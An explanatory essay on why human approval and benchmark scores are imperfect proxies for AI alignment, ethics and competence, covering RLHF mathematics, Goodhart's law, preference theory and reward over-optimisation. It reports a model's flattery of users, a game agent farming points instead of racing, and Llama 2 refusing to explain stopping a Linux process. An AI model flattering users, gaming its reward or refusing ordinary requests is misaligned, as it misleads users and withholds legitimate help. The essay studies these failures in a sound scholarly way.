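# Proxy objectives and true goals: why approval and benchmark scores are not alignment, morality or competence

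## What are approval and benchmark scores meant to stand for?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and hospitals use waiting times as a proxy for good care. Developers of artificial intelligence use proxies both during training, when they adjust a model so that human judges approve of its answers, and afterwards, when they compare models by their scores on standard tests.

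A proxy's true goal is the thing it is meant to track. People often treat several true goals for a language model (a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another) as if they were the same. One is competence, the ability to do a task such as translating a letter or finding a fault in a program. Another is alignment, which means that a system reliably acts on the aims it ought to have. People disagree about whether those are the aims of its user, its developer or society at large. A third is right conduct, which is a separate goal because a model that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions has the aims its user wants it to have and still does wrong. A competent model may fail at both alignment and right conduct.

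Approval is a person's favourable judgement of an answer when they rate it. A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and it gives each answer a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. BIG-bench, for example, has more than 200 tasks, from arithmetic to guessing a film from a row of emojis, and a model's score summarises how well it does on them.

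Replacing a goal with a measure usually narrows the goal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model is honest if it says what it believes, but they had no way to read its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true, using a public test and a count of invented facts. For harm, they first asked raters to mark answers as potentially harmful. Raters had to guess how somebody would later use the text, so the researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group.

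### One question, from the correct answer to a score

Suppose a person with a stomach ulcer asks a chatbot whether stress caused it. The correct answer is that most ulcers come from infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* or from painkillers such as ibuprofen, and that the person should ask for a test, because antibiotics can clear the infection.

A careful doctor today would endorse that answer, but an equally careful doctor in 1980 would have blamed stress and stomach acid, because nobody had yet linked the bacterium to ulcers. The best available judgement is sometimes wrong, and doctors can't avoid this kind of expert error by being more careful.

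Developers rarely have a doctor available for each question, so they pay a rater who has no medical training and a minute or two to choose between two answers. One answer names the infection and the painkillers as the causes in two dry sentences. The other is long and sympathetic, agrees that stress is the likely cause, and lays out a plan of diet and relaxation. The rater picks the long one. This is rating error, in which people approve of what looks good to them in the time they have. Ouyang and colleagues noted that it could also arise because their raters had not written the questions and could misread what the user wanted.

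The last link is the reward model, which learns from many thousands of such choices. If raters tend to favour long, warm answers, length and warmth will raise the score even on questions where every rater would have picked the short, correct answer. The resulting gap between the score and the approval it is supposed to predict is prediction error.

Approval sometimes matches the truth. When the question is what the capital of France is, nearly any rater will choose the correct answer, and a reward model will have little trouble predicting that choice. A benchmark scores answers against a key that somebody fixed in advance, so it needs no rater or reward model. The key can still contain experts' mistakes, and it covers only the questions its writer thought to ask.

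### How RLHF turns choices into a score

The standard way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model, given the question "What is the capital of France?", may continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

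InstructGPT set the three-step pattern. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with one answer preferred over the other, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs. In the third step, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

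The second step needs a rule for getting from choices to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of answer y and r(y′) for the score of a rival answer y′ to the same prompt. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. To fit the reward model, developers compute a penalty of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each recorded pair. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point below. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty as small as possible.

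The score r(y) is whatever number makes the recorded choices most probable, and nothing in the formula refers to truth or rightness. If 73 raters in 100 choose the stress answer over the infection answer, the best-fitting scores put the stress answer one point ahead. A reward model that does this has made no mistake by the formula's standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of the method, describes its reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers".

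Only differences between scores matter, as Lambert notes, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. No particular score therefore marks an answer as acceptable, and the better-liked of two false answers still gets the higher score.

In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum accuracy at 60 to 75%. A reward model therefore agrees with a rater about as often as a second rater would, which suggests that much of the remaining error lies in the choices themselves. Accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, would still be evidence only about approval even if it were high.

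### Moving the model towards the score

In the third step, the model being trained is called the policy. The term describes the model as a set of probabilities for how likely it is to give each possible answer to each prompt. Training changes these probabilities. Suppose the policy initially gives the infection answer and the stress answer half the time each, and after training gives the stress answer nine times in ten.

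KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. The appendix to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, gives the formula for two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

KL divergence is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and 0.37 for the move from 50:50 to 90:10. Computed in the other direction, from the new policy back to the old, it is 0.51. Because the two directions can give different values, mathematicians don't call KL divergence a distance, although engineers often do.

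Developers use KL divergence as a penalty in RLHF, which maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Developers choose the value of β. If the stress answer scores one point more than the infection answer, moving from 50:50 to 90:10 in its favour raises the average reward by 0.4. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which cancels most of that gain; with β at 0.1, it is 0.037. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow the reward model, and the limit is the same whether the reward model is right or wrong.

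Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same score. It draws n answers from the model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses in *Rejection Sampling* that this does not change the model itself. It does change which answers the user sees. If the model gives each of the two ulcer answers half the time and the stress answer scores higher, best-of-4 returns the infection answer only when all four draws produce it, which happens one time in sixteen.

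Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone at this stage of training. For mathematics and programming, they also reward results that a program can check, such as a correct final number or code that passes its tests. Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", as with poems or tone of voice. The ulcer question fits neither case well, because it has a right answer but no simple program can check it.

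### How goals and measures come apart

An answer can win approval and be wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to users. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". According to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, preference data that gives more weight to supportiveness than to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

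A correct answer can also lose, as the two dry sentences about infection did, and the instructions given to raters can have the same effect. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The same rater could therefore mark down a sound refusal of a dangerous request under the training instructions and prefer the same refusal under the evaluation instructions.

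A base model normally has competence without the right aim. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, George W. Bush, but then continued with text about an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A version with further training, including RLHF, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Approval was a useful guide here, and the InstructGPT results support this on a larger scale. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

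In the reverse case, a model has a reasonable aim but lacks the judgement to carry it out. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, asked how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), declined, saying it would not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Its aim of avoiding harm was reasonable, but it treated stopping a process as harming someone, even though the same reply went on to list the kill command among the tools for managing processes. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for such refusals, since the developers' data guidelines and the deployed model's standing instructions also shape them.

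Approval and benchmark scores can also disagree. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, yet the first version of its RLHF training lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark-style tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Part of their explanation was that such collections tend to contain tasks that are easy to mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

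### Goodhart's law

The usual name for the trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. Forecasters can rely on a pattern linking two economic quantities for years, then lose it when a central bank starts using it to set policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law's later history through Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it in 1997. Strathern was writing about audit in British universities, and FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, quotes the wording that became well known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

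That version is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. It is too strong if taken literally, because Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that under some statistical relations between a goal and its proxy, pushing the proxy ever higher also advances the goal.

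## Is what people prefer the same as what is good?

Many economists and some philosophers hold that being well off consists in getting what you prefer. Goodhart's law concerns measures that differ from what they measure, so on this view it does not apply to preferences. If this view is right, a reward model that perfectly predicted people's preferences would capture the true goal, at least where only those people's welfare is at stake.

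### The case for preferences

The simplest argument for aiming at preferences is that people usually know their own lives better than a developer does. Someone who asks for blunt criticism of a poem should get it, even if the developer believes encouragement would do more good, because overriding an adult's choice in this way would be paternalistic.

Disagreement about morality also makes preferences seem a better target than a moral theory. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) observes that each major Western moral theory either has strongly counterintuitive results in some cases or leaves a great deal open. Even a developer who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning, so a widely used system that followed it would impose one group's morality on the rest. Preferences seem to avoid this problem because developers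 collect them instead of choosing them.

The most developed version of the case comes from welfare economics. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, John Harsanyi argued that a person's own preferences are the only standard for what is good for that person. But he counted only the preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, after the most careful reasoning and in a calm state of mind. This excluded preferences that show in behaviour but rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion. He also excluded preferences that spring from malice or envy.

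Harsanyi had already proved, in 1955, a theorem about adding people's preferences together. It uses expected utility theory, on which a rational agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility. Suppose that each person ranks gambles in this way, that society's ranking has the same form, and that society prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

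U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers cite this theorem as a reason to build systems that maximise the aggregate of human preferences. The theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because an impartial judge would choose as if equally likely to turn out to be anyone. The theorem's proof also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, which isn't true of people who disagree about what causes ulcers.

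Much of AI research takes the preference view for granted. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. According to IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that behaviour matching people's preferences also matches their values.

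### Raw and informed preferences

The ulcer patient likes the answer that blames stress, but would prefer the other answer once told about *Helicobacter pylori*. Harsanyi's theory is the best case for relying on preferences, and it counts only the second, informed preference. Even by that theory, then, the patient's rating favors the wrong answer.

People make choices that harm them for other reasons too. Gabriel mentions addiction and giving the future far too little weight. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little opportunity or hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others". A patient who has only ever known poor medical care might give the top rating to an answer that recommends living with the pain.

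It is hard to say which corrections turn a raw preference into an informed one. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Full-Stack Alignment*, "What counts as 'full information'?" Some economists exclude choices that people make under the influence of addiction, but they must first decide that a smoker's craving is a distortion while a coffee drinker's is a taste, and a list of the person's choices can't settle that. Gabriel adds David Hume's point that a person with full information and faultless reasoning could still have any aim, including hurting somebody. Harsanyi therefore needed a separate rule against malice, which is a moral judgement and doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

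A system meant to satisfy people's preferences can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment as satisfying the preferences people express cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. A chatbot that gradually convinced its users that reassurance matters more than diagnosis would earn better ratings for the same poor advice.

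### What people want and what they owe others

Even a fully informed preference may be for something other than the person's own welfare. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen objected to economists' habit of inferring people's welfare from their choices. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop someone being tortured because the thought of it makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the torture doesn't affect your own welfare but you are ready to act against it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment, which can lead people to choose what they know is worse for them.

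Sen used a story about two boys to show that people's choices don't always reveal what they want. The boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The second boy is wrong, because the first would have taken the small apple out of politeness and still wanted the large one.

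If a boy takes a small apple, a record of his choice doesn't show whether he likes small apples or is being polite. RLHF data has the same defect. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the method treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which a developer asks users if they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers are good evidence that they would enjoy the model, but not that they think it should generate those stories, because nobody asked them what they or the developer owe to writers.

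Some preferences are about other people's lives. Gabriel's examples are preferences about strangers' sexuality or private behaviour, and the wish to see somebody fail. A system that counted these preferences would restrict or harm some people to please others.

### Does approval make an answer good?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In the first case, something other than the gods' love makes an act pious, and their love is evidence that it is. In the second, their love itself makes the act pious, so the gods could not be mistaken about which acts are pious.

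Raters may approve of an answer because it is good, in which case they can also approve of a bad one by mistake. Or the answer may be good because they approve of it, in which case they can't be mistaken. The way developers work fits the first view. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT raters written instructions on what to look for, which would have been pointless if the raters' approval was what made an answer good.

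Some philosophers define the good by the approval of a hypothetical observer rather than of actual people. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, has no personal stake or favourites, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) defines what is good for a person as what they would want their actual self to want if they had full knowledge of their situation and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk, but Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make things worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The definition uses the advice of this informed self, or ideal adviser, rather than its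 wishes for itself, because the two can differ. A patient who knew everything about *H. pylori* would not want to read a leaflet about it, but would want their ignorant self to read one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applied the idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrated the simplest step of this extrapolation with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that nobody knows how to turn such definitions into something a developer can build.

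No paid rater comes close to these conditions, and the InstructGPT figures give a rough idea of the gap. Two raters disagreed on about 27% of pairs. If an ideal observer would always prefer one response in a pair, one of the two raters chose the wrong response each time they disagreed. Raters therefore disagreed with the ideal observer at least about 14% of the time on average, and more often if both sometimes made the same mistake.

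### Which views of ethics erase the difference?

On most views of ethics, a rater's approval of an answer is different from the answer's goodness. Moral realists accept this because they think moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Utilitarians who count only pleasure and pain accept it because an answer can please a rater and cause pain later. Contractualists define right conduct by principles that people could not reasonably reject, and a quick choice between two answers doesn't test whether either follows such principles. Even expressivists, who hold that moral statements voice attitudes and do not describe facts, can consistently say that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it.

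The difference disappears on a few views. According to simple subjectivism, "this answer is good" means only "I approve of this answer", so a sincere rater cannot be wrong. But the answer is then good only in the rater's sense, and the user who receives it may disapprove. On a crude form of cultural relativism, right conduct is whatever a society approves of. Surveying a large, representative sample of that society would then measure right conduct directly, though the 40 or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were not such a sample. Error theorists think that nothing is right or wrong, so they would say there is no moral truth for approval to differ from.

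Even if satisfying people's actual preferences, however ill-informed, is what benefits them, they can still approve of something that doesn't. The ulcer patient wants the pain to stop, and prefers the stress answer only because they believe it will help. Giving them that answer satisfies their preference about the means but frustrates their preference about the end. Approval settles what is good for people only when they want the thing for its own sake and have examined it properly, as when someone has read two short poems and says which they enjoyed more.

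None of this affects competence. Whether a bacterium causes ulcers does not depend on ethics, so approval remains a proxy for correctness on factual questions, whichever ethical theory is right.

### Six things a system could align with

If approval is not the goal, developers need to say what is. Gabriel distinguished six possible goals that researchers often confuse. The table applies each to a patient who asks a chatbot, "How can I relax so that my ulcer heals?"

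| Target | What the chatbot would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain how to relax | Taking words literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | Try to help the ulcer heal | The patient may intend something unwise or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Give the soothing kind of answer the patient has chosen before | People choose things that harm them or others |
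| Informed preferences | Recommend a test for infection | A well-informed person can still have bad aims |
| Interest or well-being | Recommend the test, and perhaps urge the patient to stop smoking | What benefits one person may wrong another |
| Values | Recommend the test, but refuse to help the patient lie to jump the queue | People disagree about values |

In a well-known example of following instructions to the letter, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Revealed preferences have a technical weakness as well as a moral one, because many different goals would explain the same behaviour. They also give little guidance about emergencies, which people rarely face and which may matter most. On well-being, Gabriel notes that punishing an innocent scapegoat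 to prevent a riot might serve a society's interests and still be wrong.

Gabriel himself favours values, in the form of principles that leave people free to direct the system within moral limits. He thinks developers should look for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral views could accept, rather than for the true moral theory. He considers three ways to choose them. The first is to start from what most cultures already endorse, such as human rights. The second, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

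*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". This objection to scores based on revealed preferences does not necessarily apply to all numerical scores. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to behaviour, could in principle encode any of Gabriel's targets, although it may be an awkward way to represent some, such as social norms.

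### The attack on preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word preferentism for a cluster of four theses, and they reject all of them:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- To be aligned with one person, a system should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
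- To be aligned with many people, it should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Against the thesis about behaviour, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's values do not always reduce to a single scale. Someone choosing between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not regard the two as equal, since a small pay rise in one country would not settle the matter. They call this a preferential gap, and a single number per option cannot express it. Preferences are not basic either, because people work them out from reasons and from richer ideas such as honesty or health. A ranking leaves those reasons out, so a system has little to go on in situations the ranking does not cover.

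The standard defence of expected utility theory is that gaps in preferences can lead to losses. For example, someone might have a gap between a job in Rome and a job in Paris that remains if the Paris job pays slightly more. They might swap the better-paid Paris job for the one in Rome, and later swap Rome for the worse-paid Paris job. Each swap seems acceptable, but together they leave the person with lower pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that an agent with gaps can avoid such losses. Critics answer that an agent that plans carefully enough to avoid them will act just like one without gaps, and this dispute is unresolved. Another objection, which doesn't depend on that dispute, is that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable in the first place.

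Preferences also change, which makes them an unstable target for a system that serves one person over many years. Some changes come from learning, and a system could handle those by aiming at informed preferences. Others come from a new way of life, or from an oppressive or addictive environment, and then neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. The difficulties grow when a system serves many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no computer could work out how to maximise the satisfaction of all humanity's preferences, that no company or government has an incentive to build an impartial system of this kind, and that such a system would concentrate enormous power if it existed.

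Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role instead of with preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what its user wants, leaving hard personal choices to the user, and refusing to help harm other people. Preferences would still serve as evidence, as "proxies for our values, but not targets of alignment in and of themselves".

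They add that developers already do something close to this. RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which are standards for an assistant, rather than report a personal wish. This is a fair description of InstructGPT, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. A rater asked to judge truthfulness on the ulcer question will still mark the stress answer as truthful if they believe it.

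### Replies to the critics

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, accept the criticism of preferentism but reject negotiated standards as the remedy. They argue that people with harmful values can negotiate harmful standards, which would then gain authority because the procedure was fair. They want fixed minimum requirements instead. A system should pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only if it still meets those requirements. Developers would check each requirement against something other than approval. For instance, they could test accuracy by scoring a model's forecasts against what later happened.

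Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit on the system rather than one goal among others, because a system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works to make patients more likely to keep taking it. Their floor fits the ulcer question well because that question has a factual answer, but it helps less where the law is unjust or where people disagree about which outcome counts. They leave the choice between competing goals, such as earnings and autonomy in education, to users and to legitimate disagreement. They also concede that, to stay in use, a system can only be somewhat more honest than the society around it.

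*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also argues for fixed rules over copying what people do, but its rules are formal. One is that anybody who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. Such rules are widely accepted because they require little, and a person could follow them all and still prefer the wrong answer about ulcers.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have extended the original argument. They propose representing values in a structured form that records why people hold them and separates them from cravings and social pressure. They say this work is still mostly theoretical.

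### When raters disagree

Developers aggregate preferences whenever they fit one reward model to the choices of many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. If the developer trains on everyone's ratings, the chatbot will mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

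Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B mentions it briefly. Of 100 users, 51 gain 1 unit of welfare from getting A instead of B, and 49 lose 10 units. If each user picks the answer that is better for them, 51 choose A, and the best-fitting reward model scores A higher by ln(51/49) = 0.04. But giving all 100 users A instead of B changes total welfare by 51 − 490 = −439 units.

Training can magnify even a lead of 0.04. A policy that starts at 50:50 and reaches the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty will give A about 60% of the time if β is 0.1, and about 98% of the time if β is 0.01. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, however small its lead.

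People who care less choose less consistently, which helps a little because it lets strength of feeling affect the result. Suppose each user chooses at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their own gains and losses. The 51 who gain 1 unit then pick A only 73% of the time, while the others almost always pick B. A wins 37% of comparisons, and the reward model favours B by 0.52. But a person who loses 10 units and one who loses 1,000 will both pick B practically every time, so comparisons barely distinguish between them. If 60 people gain 3 units and 40 lose 10, A wins 57% of comparisons although the total change is −220.

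### The hidden voting rule

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which other answers are included. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count if the data covers every pair equally often. The Borda count comes from an old voting rule and, in this setting, is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives.

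If we add an answer C, which explains the grant at great length, the 51 well-off users rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the answer in each row wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority still prefers A to B, but B now comes first, about 0.7 points ahead of A in the best-fitting scores. Here the change happens to help the students who need the grant, but a different third answer would have had the opposite effect. For example, C could be replaced with D, a copy of A that includes an advertisement. If everybody likes D less than A, but the well-off users still prefer D to B, then A averages 75.5% and B only 49%, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

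Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 well-off users falsely claim to prefer C to B, A averages 51%, C 50% and B 49%, and those users get the answer they wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to do this.

They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons of this kind. In the 51–49 example, if the 49 users lost 0.1 units each instead of 10, the total change would be about +46, yet every recorded choice would be the same. The learned ranking does match average welfare when raters differ only by random noise that affects all answers alike. The Borda count also gives relatively little weight to extreme preferences, which can be a safeguard, because a rule that gave them full weight would let a few fanatics override everyone else.

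Disagreement between criteria has the same effect as disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. For a model trained only on the harmlessness half, the figure was 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary questions. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts.

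As a remedy, they trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the figure to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This method adds caution, but it does not determine whose view should prevail.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take up that question in the tradition of Harsanyi. They assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of measurable features of the system's choices, and that the developer knows the weights. A system's effect on everyone's welfare then reduces to one short list of numbers, and the developer can look for the system with the highest total welfare subject to a limit on how much anyone loses. In the grant example, a limit of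 5 units would exclude answer A. They also study a rule that follows the preferences of one person picked at random. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences under this rule, but it would still choose A 51% of the time. Their calculations require a common unit for different people's welfare, as well as strengths of preference that yes-or-no comparisons may not reveal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a unit exists in general, and they suggest rules that don't need one. A developer could give copyright holders a veto over the copying of their work, no matter how many users would enjoy it. To judge whether an answer is demeaning, the developer could ask the people it is about, since they are likely to know most about the harm.

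## Why can a good proxy fail once it is optimised?

Suppose a reward model's scores closely track answer quality, as the developer defines it, on the answers a policy normally gives. Training the policy on those scores makes high-scoring answers more common, which soon changes the mix of answers it gives. The scores may be a much worse guide to quality in the new mix.

### Three answers to one question

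Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers. If we adapt it to the ulcer question, answer A names the infection, B offers vague but harmless advice, and C blames stress at length and with great sympathy. Quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which here is warmth.

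| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Warmth | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start this is a good proxy. Across the policy's answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

RLHF with a KL penalty has a known best policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here k is 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger k means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

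| k | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 0.575 | 0.789 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, the policy raises its score mainly by replacing B with A, which also improves quality. Once B is almost gone, it can raise its score further only by replacing A with C. Mean quality peaks at 0.862 when k is about 29, and when k exceeds about 121 the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the drop in quality.

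Quality rises as long as it correlates positively with the score across the answers the policy currently gives. This rule also helps explain why models flatter users. The correlation was 0.88 for the starting mix of answers, but it became negative as training changed the mix. Best-of-n has the same effect. Best-of-4 raises mean quality to 0.844, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.466, because a hundred draws will usually include C.

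### Four kinds of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These four often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a developer picks the best-rated of a thousand answers, the winner is probably good but probably also lucky, perhaps because its rater was in a generous mood. Its true quality will tend to be lower than its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant say no choice of measure avoids this, since any inexact measure contains some error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes it as the easiest of the four types of failure to correct, because a statistician can estimate how much the rating is likely to overstate quality and adjust for it.

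In extremal failure, optimisation pushes answers into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose the answers in the training data contain at most two safety warnings, and those with two are better than those with none. A reward model that gives more points for each extra warning will be accurate on these data. Training may then produce answers with thirty warnings, which no rater saw and no user wants. In this case the reward model's rule is too simple. A measuring instrument can also fail at extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. The world itself can also behave differently at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

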